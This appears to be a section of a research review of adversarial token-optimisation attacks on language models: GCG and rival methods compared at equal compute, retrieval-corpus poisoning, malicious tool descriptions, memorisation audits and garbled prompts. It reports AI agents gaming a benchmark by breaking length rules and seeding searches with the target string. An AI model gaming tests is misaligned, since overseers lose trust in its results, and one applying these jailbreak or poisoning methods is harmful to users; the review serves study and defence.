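All the methods so far start again for each new request, unless the searcher is looking for a universal suffix. AmpleGCG, which Liao and Sun published in 2024, does the search in advance. They ran GCG, collected the suffixes that worked, and trained a language model to produce more like them. This avoids the rounding problem, because a language model's output already consists of real tokens. The method still needs GCG to supply its training data, and collecting that data and training the generator is worthwhile only for someone who wants many suffixes. Neither of the two large comparisons below includes AmpleGCG, so how it would rank at equal compute is unknown.

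### A comparison at equal compute

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 methods on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B. Each method started from random tokens and searched for a 20-token suffix that would make the model likely to begin its reply affirmatively. They used 15 harmful requests and ran each search with three random seeds, which gave 45 runs per method on each model. Every run was limited to 3×10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly as many as one original GCG run uses. For each of the 180 combinations of model, request and seed, they ranked the methods by the lowest loss they reached, and then averaged the ranks.

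| Method | Mean rank out of 14 | Uses the model's gradient | Candidates tested per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | about 3 | Yes | 128 |
| MAC | about 3.5 | Yes | 256 |
| GCG | about 4.5 | Yes | 512 |
| RAL | about 5 | No | 32 |
| HotFlip | last | Yes | None |

Two methods differ significantly only if they are at least 1.48 ranks apart. PAL is significantly better than GCG, but not significantly different from MAC. RAL, the best gradient-free method, is not significantly different from GCG. The relaxation methods GBDA and PEZ did worse, as did the two beam searches, BEAST and AdvDecoding. The beam searches were at a disadvantage because they stop once they have built a full sequence, which took less than a tenth of the permitted compute.

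When Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods by how often the full replies complied, instead of by loss, the order was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation). They repeated the comparison on four embedding models, which search engines use to match passages to queries. This time, the methods searched for a sequence to add to a passage so that the passage would rank highly for certain queries. The resulting order had a correlation of 0.94 with the first ranking, and PAL, MAC and GCG again took the top three places.

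Cutting the computing budget to a third barely changed the ranking, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the original. Cutting it to a thirtieth lowered the correlation to 0.58, and the beam searches moved up because they make quick progress and then stall. PAL came first and HotFlip last at every budget. Ben-Tov and Sharif also combined MAC's momentum with PAL's settings, which gave the best average rank of all, though not by a significant margin.

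In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 12B, the fixed affirmative target itself limited performance, and adding attention or refusal-direction terms to the loss did not consistently help.

### How much the gradient contributes

HotFlip chooses tokens by gradient alone, without testing candidates, and it came last by a significant margin. RAL tests candidates without using a gradient, and it roughly matched GCG. On these tasks, testing candidates matters more than having a gradient to choose them.

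RAL and GCG differ in more than their use of the gradient, so comparing them doesn't show that the gradient adds nothing. RAL tests only 32 candidates per step, so it can take about 16 steps with the computing that GCG needs for one. Those extra steps may make up for choosing candidates without a gradient.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of random swaps would lower the loss. A batch of 512 random swaps would contain about ten improvements, but a program that makes one swap per step would use only the best of them. If it split the same 512 tests into 16 batches of 32, each batch would have a 48 per cent chance of containing an improvement, so the program could expect to make seven or eight improvements, one after another. Later in the search, when perhaps one random swap in a thousand still helps, it would average only about one improvement per 32 small batches. A gradient that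 puts more useful swaps on the shortlist should matter most at that stage.

PAL and RAL are more alike. PAL, which uses a gradient, beat RAL by about two ranks, a significant difference, but it also tests four times as many candidates per step, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient either. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) used a stricter control, with the same number of steps, candidates and starting points for both methods, and found that GCG did not significantly outperform a greedy search without gradients.

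Random gibberish is not enough to steer a model, so the search is essential. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) compared suffixes of random tokens with suffixes from a version of GCG that replaces the exact gradient with a prediction that takes less computation. The random suffixes did much worse in every setting where this version of GCG had any success. Its successes also suggest that a rough gradient can still be useful.

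Gradients appear to matter far more when the target is difficult. Panfilov and colleagues tested 33 published methods, with equal compute, on making models output ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. GCG reached a mean loss of 4.4 across five models. Genetic search reached 10.5, random search 12.3 and BEAST 13.6, although this time BEAST could restart until its budget ran out. These figures appear to be averages per token. If so, a model that spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary would score between about 10.4 and 12.5, so the gradient-free methods achieved almost nothing.

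The type of target probably explains much of the difference from Ben-Tov and Sharif's results. A chat model often begins replies with phrases like "Sure, here is", so many changes to the input can make such an opening more likely, but it has no tendency to produce ten unrelated tokens. Putting those same tokens in the input is one of the few changes that might help, and a random draw from a vocabulary of 128,000 has only a 1 in 128,000 chance of picking a particular one. The gradient can identify it directly. RAL was not among the 33 methods, so nobody knows whether it would have done better than the other gradient-free searches.

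### Search methods designed by AI agents

Panfilov and colleagues compared the 33 methods as a starting point for their main aim, which was to see whether AI agents could invent better ones. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, the code and results of all the published methods. In each of 100 rounds, the agent wrote a new method, ran it and examined the score. Each method was a program that searched for nonsense sequences, and the agent never wrote the sequences itself.

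For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a program that tunes a method's settings without changing how the method works. They ran 100 trials for each of 25 published methods. The table shows the mean loss on new random targets, averaged over the five models.

| Method | Family | Standard settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent-designed method | Relaxation | 1.85 | n/a |
| TAO | GCG refinement | 3.26 | 3.46 |
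| I-GCG | GCG refinement | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| MAC | GCG refinement | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| GCG | Original | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| Projected gradient descent | Relaxation | 4.44 | not reported |
| ADC | Relaxation | 4.47 | 6.03 |

Relaxation can work, since the agents' best methods build on ADC, a relaxation method that starts with broad blends and gradually restricts them to fewer tokens. GBDA and PEZ did badly in both comparisons, with losses of about 11 here, but projected gradient descent and ADC, which Ben-Tov and Sharif didn't test, came close to GCG. Rounding seems manageable if a method narrows the blends early enough.

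Panfilov and colleagues found little that was fundamentally new in the agents' work. Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings, and the few original ideas were mostly ways to get a stuck search moving again. The library of earlier methods was crucial, since the best loss on the development targets was 0.12 with it and 2.12 with GCG alone, even though the agent could still use the internet. The agents' methods also outperformed the published ones against a safety filter and against a model trained to resist injected instructions.

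The improvement did not extend to Llama-2-7B, where the two best agent-designed methods scored 4.17 and 4.49, slightly worse than untuned GCG (4.15) and much worse than tuned GCG (3.05). This is surprising because the agent had spent 44 of its 100 rounds on that model.

Some agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving the search. In a separate run, the Claude agent made its suffixes longer than the rules allowed, tried many random seeds, and started new runs from the best suffix of earlier ones. These changes lowered the loss during development but didn't help on new targets. An agent based on GPT-5.5 started its search from the target string itself, which was possible because the suffix was longer than the target. This lowered the loss to 0.04 on new targets, but only by exploiting the test, and the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

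### Why claims of improvement are hard to compare

Human researchers can inflate their results in similar ways without meaning to. They usually tune their new method carefully but compare it with GCG at its 2023 settings. In Panfilov and colleagues' tests, tuning GCG lowered its loss from 4.43 to 3.26, matching TAO, the second-best of the 33 published methods at standard settings. A paper that compared an improved method with untuned GCG could therefore report a clear advance that GCG would match after an afternoon of tuning. Tuning can also make a method worse. Optuna tuned every method on a single model, and ADC got worse on average as a result.

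Many papers also give each method the same number of steps, even though a step takes far more compute in some methods than in others. A GCG step takes about as much compute as 515 forward passes, compared with 32 for RAL and about three for Soft-GCG. Running time isn't a reliable measure either, because it depends on the quality of the code. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran their own version of GCG against nanoGCG, a popular implementation of the same algorithm, with identical settings. The two reached about the same loss, but one took 60 minutes and the other 149.

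Even in fair tests, which method works best can depend on the task. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, search for a suffix that makes "Sure" likely before they work on the rest of the target. In their tests, this raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2 from 19.5 to 39 per cent. On random targets, the same method did worse than GCG, with a loss of 5.33. Both results may be correct, because the method relies on the first word being the main obstacle, and a random string has no such word. GCG++, a refinement proposed alongside PAL, scored 6.83 on the same random targets, although PAL itself leads Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking.

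A method published in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell what caused an improvement. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breadth Beats Depth* that GCG wastes effort by following a single suffix for 500 steps. Their program makes ten separate runs of 30 steps, then continues four of the resulting suffixes for 50 more steps each, also 500 steps in total. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate of GCG's universal suffix rose from 43.7 to 78.7 per cent.

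Xiao and colleagues changed how they selected suffixes as well as the breadth of the search. GCG chooses a universal suffix by its average loss, which can fall because easy requests become even easier while hard ones still fail. Xiao and colleagues also looked at how many requests had a low loss and at the average loss on the hardest half. The success rate was 55.0 per cent when they used these extra criteria only to decide which runs to continue, and 65.2 per cent when they used them only for the final choice. Better selection therefore accounts for a large part of the gain. They also found separate evidence that breadth helps. With the total fixed at 500 steps, suffixes from several starting runs generally did better than those from one on seven other models, and about ten runs often worked best.

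The method also cut GCG's search time from 471 to 195 minutes. Xiao and colleagues credit the staged search, but the same number of steps should take about the same time unless some runs were done in parallel. The paper also needs checking because all the standard deviations in one table, for suffixes found on a second model, are placeholders, according to its caption.

Two different methods are called I-GCG. Xiao and colleagues also tested their approach on the one by Jia and colleagues. Panfilov and colleagues' table uses the name for a method by Li and colleagues and lists Jia's as MC-GCG. At standard settings, Jia's method had a loss of 3.88 and Li's had 3.43, so a reader who matched the two papers by name would give Jia's method the wrong score.

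## What can these sequences make a model do, and how reliably?

Refusals have attracted most of the attention since 2023, but the same search can target any string. It can also target any score a program can compute, such as how closely a passage matches a search query. Some targets are much easier to reach than others.

### Forcing a chosen sentence

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, tested how well GCG could make chat models write both ordinary and harmful text. They took 200 texts from each of four sources: opening sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, first sentences of corporate emails, and the harmful strings from the 2023 GCG tests. For each text, GCG had 1,000 steps to find a 20-token user message that would make the model produce it. Cherepanova and Zou called the resulting messages "LM Babel". A message succeeded only if the reply contained the exact target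 text when the model always chose its most probable next token.

| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Toxic strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

These rates are historical, since all four models are now outdated. In one harmless case, the target for Llama-2-7B was a headline about a Manchester Airport building that stayed closed after a crack appeared in a wall. The successful message included the fragments "Airport building retr remain" and "Wall At Gate". Llama-2 produced the headline, then attributed the story to the Liverpool Gazette, a name that also appeared in the message. This message was unusually easy to follow. On average, only about two of a message's 20 tokens came from its target, and messages that shared more tokens with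 their targets were not significantly more successful.

Longer targets were much harder to produce. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the success rate was 91 per cent on Vicuna-7B and 71 per cent on Llama-2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it fell below 20 per cent on Vicuna-7B and below 10 per cent on Llama-2-7B. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the message mainly affects the first few tokens of the reply, because later tokens depend increasingly on what the model has already written.

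A longer target also gives the model more chances to make an error, but that explains only a small part of the drop. If each token had the same independent chance of being right, a 91 per cent success rate on 10-token targets would imply about 81 per cent on 22-token targets. The drop may also occur partly because a 20-token sequence can specify only so much. When Llama-2-7B received 30 tokens instead, its success rate rose from 40 to 67 per cent on Wikipedia sentences and from 29 to 47 per cent on headlines.

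The search's success also depends on how natural the target is to the model. When the targets were strings of random tokens, the success rate was below 3 per cent. Such targets are still not easy with better methods, as the losses in Panfilov and colleagues' comparison showed.

### Did safety training reach these inputs?

The toxic strings were the easiest to elicit from all four models, even though developers had trained the models not to produce toxic text. Cherepanova and Zou infer that this training did not extend to inputs so unlike ordinary language.

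The toxic strings may have been easier for other reasons. They and the Wikipedia sentences had the lowest average perplexity of the four sources, meaning they were the most predictable to the models. The comparison also doesn't control for target length. The gap depends partly on the scoring rule, too. When Cherepanova and Zou counted any reply very close in meaning to the target as a success, Vicuna-7B's success rates were 80 per cent on Wikipedia and 83 per cent on toxic strings. For Vicuna-13B the order reversed, with 84 per cent on Wikipedia and 80 per cent on toxic strings. The toxic strings stayed clearly ahead only on the Llama-2 models.

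A different experiment in the paper gives their inference better support. Cherepanova and Zou measured how likely each target was after a plain request to repeat it and after the nonsense message. On Llama-2-7B, plain requests gave an average loss per token of 1.9 for Wikipedia sentences and 2.5 for toxic strings, so the toxic strings were harder to elicit. With nonsense messages, the losses were 0.60 and 0.48, so the toxic strings were easier to elicit. Llama-2-13B showed the same reversal. Whatever made the Llama-2 models less likely to repeat toxic strings on request gave no comparable protection against the search.

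The experiment did not include a version of Llama-2 without safety training. On such a model, the search might have succeeded with 55 per cent of the toxic strings, as it did on Llama-2-7B, or with 90 per cent. If the figure were 90 per cent, safety training would have made toxic strings considerably harder to force, though no harder than ordinary sentences.

### Small changes usually break them

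Cherepanova and Zou tested how exact a successful message has to be by randomly removing, replacing or reordering some of its tokens and checking whether the model still produced the target. They repeated each change with five random seeds and averaged the results.

Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70 per cent of the successful messages. Elsewhere, the paper reports a success rate below 20 per cent after removing one token, which would mean that more than 80 per cent broke. Changing two or more tokens broke over 90 per cent, and reordering at least four broke over 95 per cent.

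Removing all the punctuation broke 97 per cent of the messages for the Llama-2 models, but punctuation may not have a special role. These messages were often full of brackets, quotation marks and slashes, so removing the punctuation would usually delete several tokens at once, and two changes were already enough to break most messages.

The scoring rule exaggerates the fragility somewhat because it counts a reply with one wrong word as a failure. But in the original tests, most replies either matched the target exactly or were quite different from it, so most of the failures probably weren't near misses.

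A sequence can work in many settings and still fail when its own tokens are changed slightly. The search for a universal suffix tests candidates on many requests but does not select for suffixes that survive such changes. Some defences exploit this fragility by altering the input before the model reads it. The fragility also makes an ordinary user very unlikely to type a working sequence by accident.

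### Pushing a passage up the search results

Many search systems, including those that fetch documents for chat assistants, use an embedding model to turn each query and each passage into a single vector. They return the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. Someone who can add text to the collection, for example by editing a public wiki, can construct a passage whose vector is similar to those of many queries. Researchers call this corpus poisoning.

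Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, started from a random passage of 50 tokens and used HotFlip's gradient estimate to swap tokens over 5,000 steps. For a passage *a* and queries *q*₁ to *q*ₘ, the number to raise was the average similarity:

average similarity = [E(q₁) · E(a) + … + E(qₘ) · E(a)] / m = Q · E(a)

Here *E* gives the vector for a text, the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and *Q* is the average of the query vectors. The program therefore needs only one target vector, however many queries there are. To create several passages, Zhong and colleagues grouped queries with similar vectors and searched for one passage per group.

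In tests on Contriever, a widely studied embedding model, a single optimised passage among 2.6 million appeared in the top 20 results for 84 per cent of new queries. Ten passages raised this to 98 per cent. Fifty passages optimised on general-knowledge questions reached the top 20 for 94 per cent of queries in a collection of financial questions. Contriever was unusually vulnerable, however. On the same general-knowledge questions, 50 passages reached the top 20 for only 19 to 34 per cent of queries on three other models, and it took 500 to do so for at least half the queries on every model.

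Pure gibberish is of little use for spreading a message, so Zhong and colleagues also started passages with a false claim and optimised only the tokens after it. On Contriever, the success rate fell to 12 per cent with one passage and 60 per cent with ten. An older keyword-matching search method was unaffected, even when the researchers designed passages for it.

In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) made the test more realistic by starting every passage with a chosen message, followed by 100 optimised tokens. They also dealt with the round-trip problem, in which a sequence can turn into different tokens once it is stored as text. This had badly weakened the earlier method. On the embedding model E5, that method's passages reached the top ten for 35 per cent of known queries, while copying the query into the passage worked for 59 per cent.

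Their own method, GASLITE, discards candidates whose tokens change when converted to text and back. It also averages gradients over several altered versions of the sequence, much as ARCA does, and swaps several tokens per step. In one illustration, the message is "Voldemort was right all along!" and the added text begins "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy". The combined text would rank highly for questions about Harry Potter.

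GASLITE's reliability depended mainly on how much the searcher knew about the queries:

| Queries targeted | Passages added to 8.8 million | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | Ranked first for every query tested, on all nine models |
| New queries about a known subject | 10 | In the top ten for more than half of queries, on six of nine models |
| New queries about anything | 100 | In the top ten for 5 to 20 per cent of queries, on most models |

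The formula helps explain this pattern. Questions about Harry Potter have similar vectors, so their average is close to most of them. An average over questions about politics, cooking and finance may not be close to any of them. To estimate how much a better search could achieve, Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated the success rate of a hypothetical passage whose vector matched the average exactly. With ten passages aimed at one subject, GASLITE reached most of that limit on every model, so most of the variation between models comes from the models themselves rather than the search.

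Newer embedding models are vulnerable too. GASLITE did about as well on Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT as on the average older model, while Stella, a larger model, was slightly more robust. In their 2026 TROPT paper, Ben-Tov and Sharif also targeted an OpenAI embedding model whose weights are not public, using a version of random search that needs only the model's outputs. They got ten passages into the top ten for most of the new Harry Potter queries they tried. The demonstration was small and covered one subject, but it shows that hiding the weights does not prevent this kind of search.

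Corpus poisoning is more reliable than forcing a model to produce an exact sentence, partly because many more sequences will work. A poisoned passage only has to be more similar to the query than nearly all the other passages, and for many queries the other passages aren't very similar.

### Misleading classifiers and assistants that use tools

Classifiers are even easier targets, because a program usually has to push only one score past another. The early work on news articles and film reviews showed this. In 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a single sequence could make a popular detector of malicious instructions mislabel the vast majority of new examples.

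Errors matter more when a model can act, and many assistants can now call tools, which are programs that search files, send messages or make purchases. The assistant usually chooses a tool by reading its description, so whoever writes the description can influence the choice. In *From Allies to Adversaries* (2024), a malicious tool's description combined an optimised sequence with plain claims that the tool was official and essential to the system. The attack's aims included stealing private data, blocking the service and getting the assistant to call tools it didn't need.

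*SEAL* (2026) steers tool choice less directly, by searching for a sequence that raises the probability of certain words in the assistant's written reasoning rather than of the tool call itself. Those words then lead the assistant to choose the tool. As with the affirmative openings used against refusals, this depends on the model continuing consistently with what it has already written. The loss also penalises high perplexity, so that the sequence looks less like gibberish.

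Ordinary prose may mislead a tool-using assistant better than nonsense does. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a harmless tool's description, using feedback from another assistant. The resulting descriptions were ordinary prose. They succeeded in up to 92.13 per cent of tests and outperformed four earlier methods. Fluent text has a more obvious way to work here than when the goal is, for example, an exact string of random tokens, because a tool description is supposed to persuade an assistant to use the tool.

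### Recovering memorised text

Language models can repeat some of their training data word for word, which matters in disputes over copyright and privacy. A common test gives the model the beginning of a text and checks whether it produces the rest. A developer can make a model pass this test by telling it not to continue famous passages, even though its weights still store the text.

Searching for a prompt that draws out the text avoids this problem but creates another. As the LM Babel results show, a search can often force out a sentence whether or not the model has memorised it, because the prompt itself can carry much of the information. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, therefore consider how short the prompt can be. Their adversarial compression ratio is:

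ratio = number of tokens in the target / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly

Schwarzschild and colleagues count a text from the training data as memorised if the ratio of its length to that of the shortest prompt that produces it is above 1. A 24-token sentence whose shortest prompt has six tokens has a ratio of 4. In one example, they asked Llama-2-7B-Chat for a famous quote and let the search add tokens to the request. Adding two tokens, "Iron imper", was enough to produce a line that begins "Imperfection is beauty, madness is genius". With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are only about a billion possible two-token sequences, far fewer than the possible sentences of that length, so most of the information must have come from the model.

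Nobody can check every possible prompt, so the program estimates the shortest one that works. It starts with five random tokens and runs GCG for up to 200 steps. If GCG finds a working prompt, the program tries again with one token fewer. If not, it adds five tokens and allows more steps. A better search might find a shorter prompt, so the reported ratio can be too low but not too high.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the measure on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public training data. The average ratio for 100 famous quotes was 1.17, and 47 per cent of the quotes counted as memorised. Larger Pythia models memorised more. No random strings counted as memorised, nor did any news sentences published after the training data was collected.

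The result for random strings offers limited reassurance because counting alone almost guarantees it. Each prompt produces only one output, and there are far fewer short prompts than long strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, at most about one random string in 32,000 could have a prompt shorter than itself. The news sentences are a better test because they resemble the training data, so a model could have compressed them.

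The measure may sometimes mistake a familiar idea or a near copy for an exact memory. When ChatGPT paraphrased the famous quotes, fewer counted as memorised, but 11 per cent still did, even though most of the new wordings were probably absent from the training data. A stricter threshold would reduce such errors. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest comparing the ratio with that of an ordinary text-compression program, which would leave far fewer texts counted as memorised. They also acknowledge that a request to count from 1 to 1,000 has a very high ratio, even though the model can work out the answer.

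The measure is particularly useful for testing unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget something. Schwarzschild and colleagues taught a small model facts about 200 fictional authors, then trained it to forget 5 per cent of them. After 16 steps, the model could no longer complete any of the answers it was meant to forget exactly, but short prompts could still make it produce a considerable share of them.

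Results for a version of Llama-2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books are less consistent. Schwarzschild and colleagues could elicit 57 per cent of their Harry Potter texts before unlearning and 50 per cent afterwards, and concluded that the method had failed. Cherepanova and Zou used their own 60 target texts and did not require short prompts. Their success rate fell from 66 to 36 per cent, and the targets also became less predictable to the model, so they concluded that unlearning had made the content considerably harder to produce but had not removed it.

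### Auditing a model before release

Developers can also choose an output that a model should never produce, such as a customer's address or an insult, and use the same searches to look for an input that produces it. Jones and colleagues designed ARCA for this purpose. Ben-Tov and Sharif list further uses, including checking for memorised text, testing unlearning, and detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted during training and triggered by a particular phrase. In one demonstration, they used GCG to find a text prompt that made an image generator produce a close likeness of a given image.

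*Silent Guardian* (2023) uses this kind of search to protect text that its owner doesn't want a language model to exploit. The search targets the end token, which marks the end of a model's output, so that a model given the protected text would stop instead of processing it.

Searching for these sequences is practical for a limited list of outputs. Cherepanova and Zou needed roughly 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor for 200 targets on one model, or about half an hour each. Schwarzschild and colleagues could measure a highly compressible text in a few minutes on a more modest processor, but the worst cases took about ten hours. Checking an entire training set would take far too much computing time.

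If an auditor's search makes a model print someone's address, the model may have memorised it, or the optimised prompt may have supplied it. Auditors can help separate these explanations by limiting the prompt's length and by barring words that would reveal the answer, as Wallace and colleagues did with opinion words.

Carlini and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 showed that a search can miss prompts that exist. Auditors can therefore prove that an output is possible by getting the model to produce it, but a failed search doesn't prove that the output is impossible.

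## Is there any meaning in them?

There are three main explanations of why nonsense sequences work. The sequences may be noise, meaning that the search has found an accident in one model's weights and the tokens have no other connection with the output. They may be damaged language, made up of ordinary words that the search has cut short, translated or put in the wrong order. Or they may contain patterns in text that models learn from but people don't notice.

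These explanations lead to different predictions. If the sequences are noise, they should fail on a model with different weights, and nobody should be able to explain why one token matters more than another. If they are damaged language, they should stop working once the recognisable words are removed, and a person who knows the output should be able to pick those words out. If they are hidden patterns, they should work without any recognisable words. Models learn from similar text, so the sequences could work on several models under either of the last two explanations. Success on a second model is therefore evidence against noise, but it does not distinguish between the other two.

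### The dispute over DALL-E 2's "hidden vocabulary"

The argument became public in 2022 with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model that made pictures from written descriptions. Any text in its pictures usually came out as gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) asked for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then used some of the resulting gibberish as prompts. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They concluded that DALL-E 2 seemed to have its own vocabulary, and that the farmers might be discussing birds that were getting at their vegetables.

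No search program chose these phrases. They came from the model's own pictures, and the researchers kept the ones that worked.

Words in a real vocabulary have fairly stable meanings and can be combined. The phrases had these properties only some of the time. When Daras and Dimakis put "eating" between the bird phrase and one that seemed to mean bugs, some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. On its own, the bug phrase produced bugs or pests in about half the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. In some artistic styles, the bird phrase produced flying insects. They also said that reliable phrases were hard to find.

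Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, denied that anyone had found a secret language, according to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*. Daras and Dimakis had asked for an image of two whales talking about food, and its subtitles, typed back in as a prompt, had produced seafood. When Hilton repeated the test, his subtitles read "Evve waeles", according to IFLScience's *Text to image AI has created its own secret language, researcher claims*. He took this to be either nonsense or a corruption of "whales", and thought the earlier result was luck. Adding "3D render" to some of the other phrases changed what they produced, but he accepted that the bird phrase gave birds every time.

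*Do AI systems really have their own secret language?*, an article in The Conversation, pointed out that DALL-E 2 had no way to reject a prompt. It produced a picture whatever the user typed, so a striking picture is weak evidence that the prompt means anything, especially if someone picked it from many. The bird phrase is better evidence because it repeatedly gave the same result.

Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, suggested that the phrase produced birds because "Apoploe" resembles the Latin names of two bird families, Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weavers). DALL-E 2's tokenizer splits unfamiliar words into pieces, and "Apoploe" shares its pieces with the beginnings of both names.

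Millière made up words from word fragments to show that the fragments can have this effect. "Uccoisegeljaros" combines parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, and DALL-E 2 generated pictures of birds from it. Other invented words contained no meaningful fragments but resembled a certain kind of word, such as "Valtorigiano", which produced pictures of old Italian towns.

Some of these words also worked on DALL-E mini, a smaller model with a different design, training data and tokenizer, but others didn't. "Voiscellpajaraux", another blend of words for birds, produced houses. Millière suggested that this might be a different kind of success, because both the word and the houses looked French. But the theory is hard to test if birds are evidence for fragments and French houses are evidence for general resemblance, since few results could then count against it.

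Millière's examples show that fragments can produce consistent pictures, but not that fragments explain "Apoploe vesrreaitais". He presented sample pictures without measuring success rates, and outsiders couldn't inspect DALL-E 2 to find out which pieces of the phrase mattered. Daras and Dimakis conjectured that the model's internal vector for the phrase lay close to its vector for "bird". This could be true whether the cause was Latin, a hidden pattern or an accident.

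### Garbled prompts with the same effect as readable ones

With language models, researchers can measure how similar the effects of two prompts are. The star-formation prompt at the start of this reference comes from a study of this kind, in which Melamed and colleagues compared prompts by their Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = average of [log p(answer | original prompt) − log p(answer | substitute prompt)]

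The average is over the model's answers to the original prompt. Assuming natural logarithms, the garbled prompt's divergence of 4.4 means that a typical answer was about 80 times less likely after it than after the original. After GPT-4's readable guess, with a divergence of 16.3, a typical answer was about 12 million times less likely. These ratios build up over many tokens. In a 100-token answer, a divergence of 4.4 would make each token only about 4 per cent less likely on average, and one of 16.3 about 15 per cent.

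The first term in the formula doesn't depend on the substitute, so the search can ignore it and look for the substitute that makes the sampled answers most likely. This is maximum likelihood estimation. Melamed and colleagues ran the search with GCG on 100 prompts, using 100 answers to each.

The results depended heavily on where the search began. When it started from arbitrary tokens, the garbled prompt beat GPT-4's guess on only 54 of the 100 prompts. When it started from GPT-4's guess, the garbled prompt beat that guess on 92. The most successful gibberish had therefore begun as readable English on the right subject, and some of that English may have remained in the final prompt.

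The printed examples suggest that it did. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the program returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". "Aerate soil" and "ways" are intact, and "két" is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which leaves out the number. That omission may partly explain why the guess scored 19.4 and the garbled prompt 3.7.

Another garbled prompt replaces a request for an opinion on problems that using AI could cause. It contains the words "problem которы vil causedə To use". The Cyrillic word is the Russian for "which" with its last letter missing, and "vil" is Danish for "will". The mixture is much like Millière's blends of several languages, although a program produced it.

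Melamed and colleagues tested whether only the recognisable words in garbled prompts matter by replacing each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown token. This generally changed the effect of the garbled prompts more than that of the original prompts, so the strange tokens did matter. But the test doesn't show that they carried meaning, because ordinary sentences contain words such as "the" that a model can easily do without, and the marker is an unusual input that may disrupt a short, garbled prompt.

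Shuffling the tokens gave mixed results. On Pythia and Phi-2, two families of small open models, it almost always disrupted the original more than the garbled version, as one would expect if the garbled version were closer to a list of keywords. On Vicuna there was no clear difference, and on Mistral-7B shuffling usually disrupted the garbled version more.

Melamed and colleagues also gave 100 garbled prompts from Vicuna-7B to other models, all now outdated. GPT-4 rated how well each reply answered the original request on a scale of 1 to 3. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 prompts, Vicuna-7B itself for 71, and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. If the prompts had worked only because of accidents in Vicuna's weights, Gemini Pro should not have matched it. A capable model may just be good at reading damaged text. But all these prompts started from GPT-4's readable guesses, so we can't tell from the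 ratings whether gibberish produced without those guesses would have worked as well.

### What each token contributes

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues examined garbled prompts token by token in *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024, revised 2025). They had Pythia-6.9B, a model without chat training, continue passages from Wikipedia. For each continuation, they then searched for a ten-token prompt that would produce exactly the same text. They left out continuations that closely matched the real article, because the model might have memorised those. This gave them 208 garbled prompts, with continuations averaging about eight tokens.

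They first deleted tokens one at a time, as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2 per cent of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens each. Almost half of the deleted tokens were digits, punctuation, pieces of code or unusual characters, compared with about a quarter of those that remained. The search has to fill all ten positions, so some tokens are probably only filler.

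Next, they replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. Together, the two tests separate four kinds of token:

| Kind of token | Effect of deleting it | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unused | None | Not tested |
| Filler | Changes the output | Many unrelated tokens work equally well |
| Keyword | Changes the output | Only a few tokens work, often with related meanings |
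| Last token | Nearly always changes the output | Almost any replacement changes the output completely |

Pythia continued one prompt, made up of two end-of-text markers and the words "unbelievable deep intuitive", with "understanding of the human condition". Replacing "unbelievable" with "lands" did not change the continuation. The last word, "intuitive", leads naturally to "understanding", and such a link was typical of the garbled prompts. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside these prompts never occur in Pythia's training text, but the last token of the prompt and the first token of the continuation form a pair about as common as those in ordinary writing.

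For 76.4 per cent of the tokens, at least one substitute left the output unchanged. But the median token had only 15 such substitutes out of 10,000, so a random replacement would usually change the output. The mean was 303 because some fillers had a very large number of working substitutes.

Keywords behave somewhat like words with near-synonyms. "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". Some replacements also changed the output in a sensible way. When Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt, "the largest city in Arizona" became "the largest city in Canada". Most examples are less clear, and the overall tendency is weak. When a replacement changed just one word of the output, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the original token.

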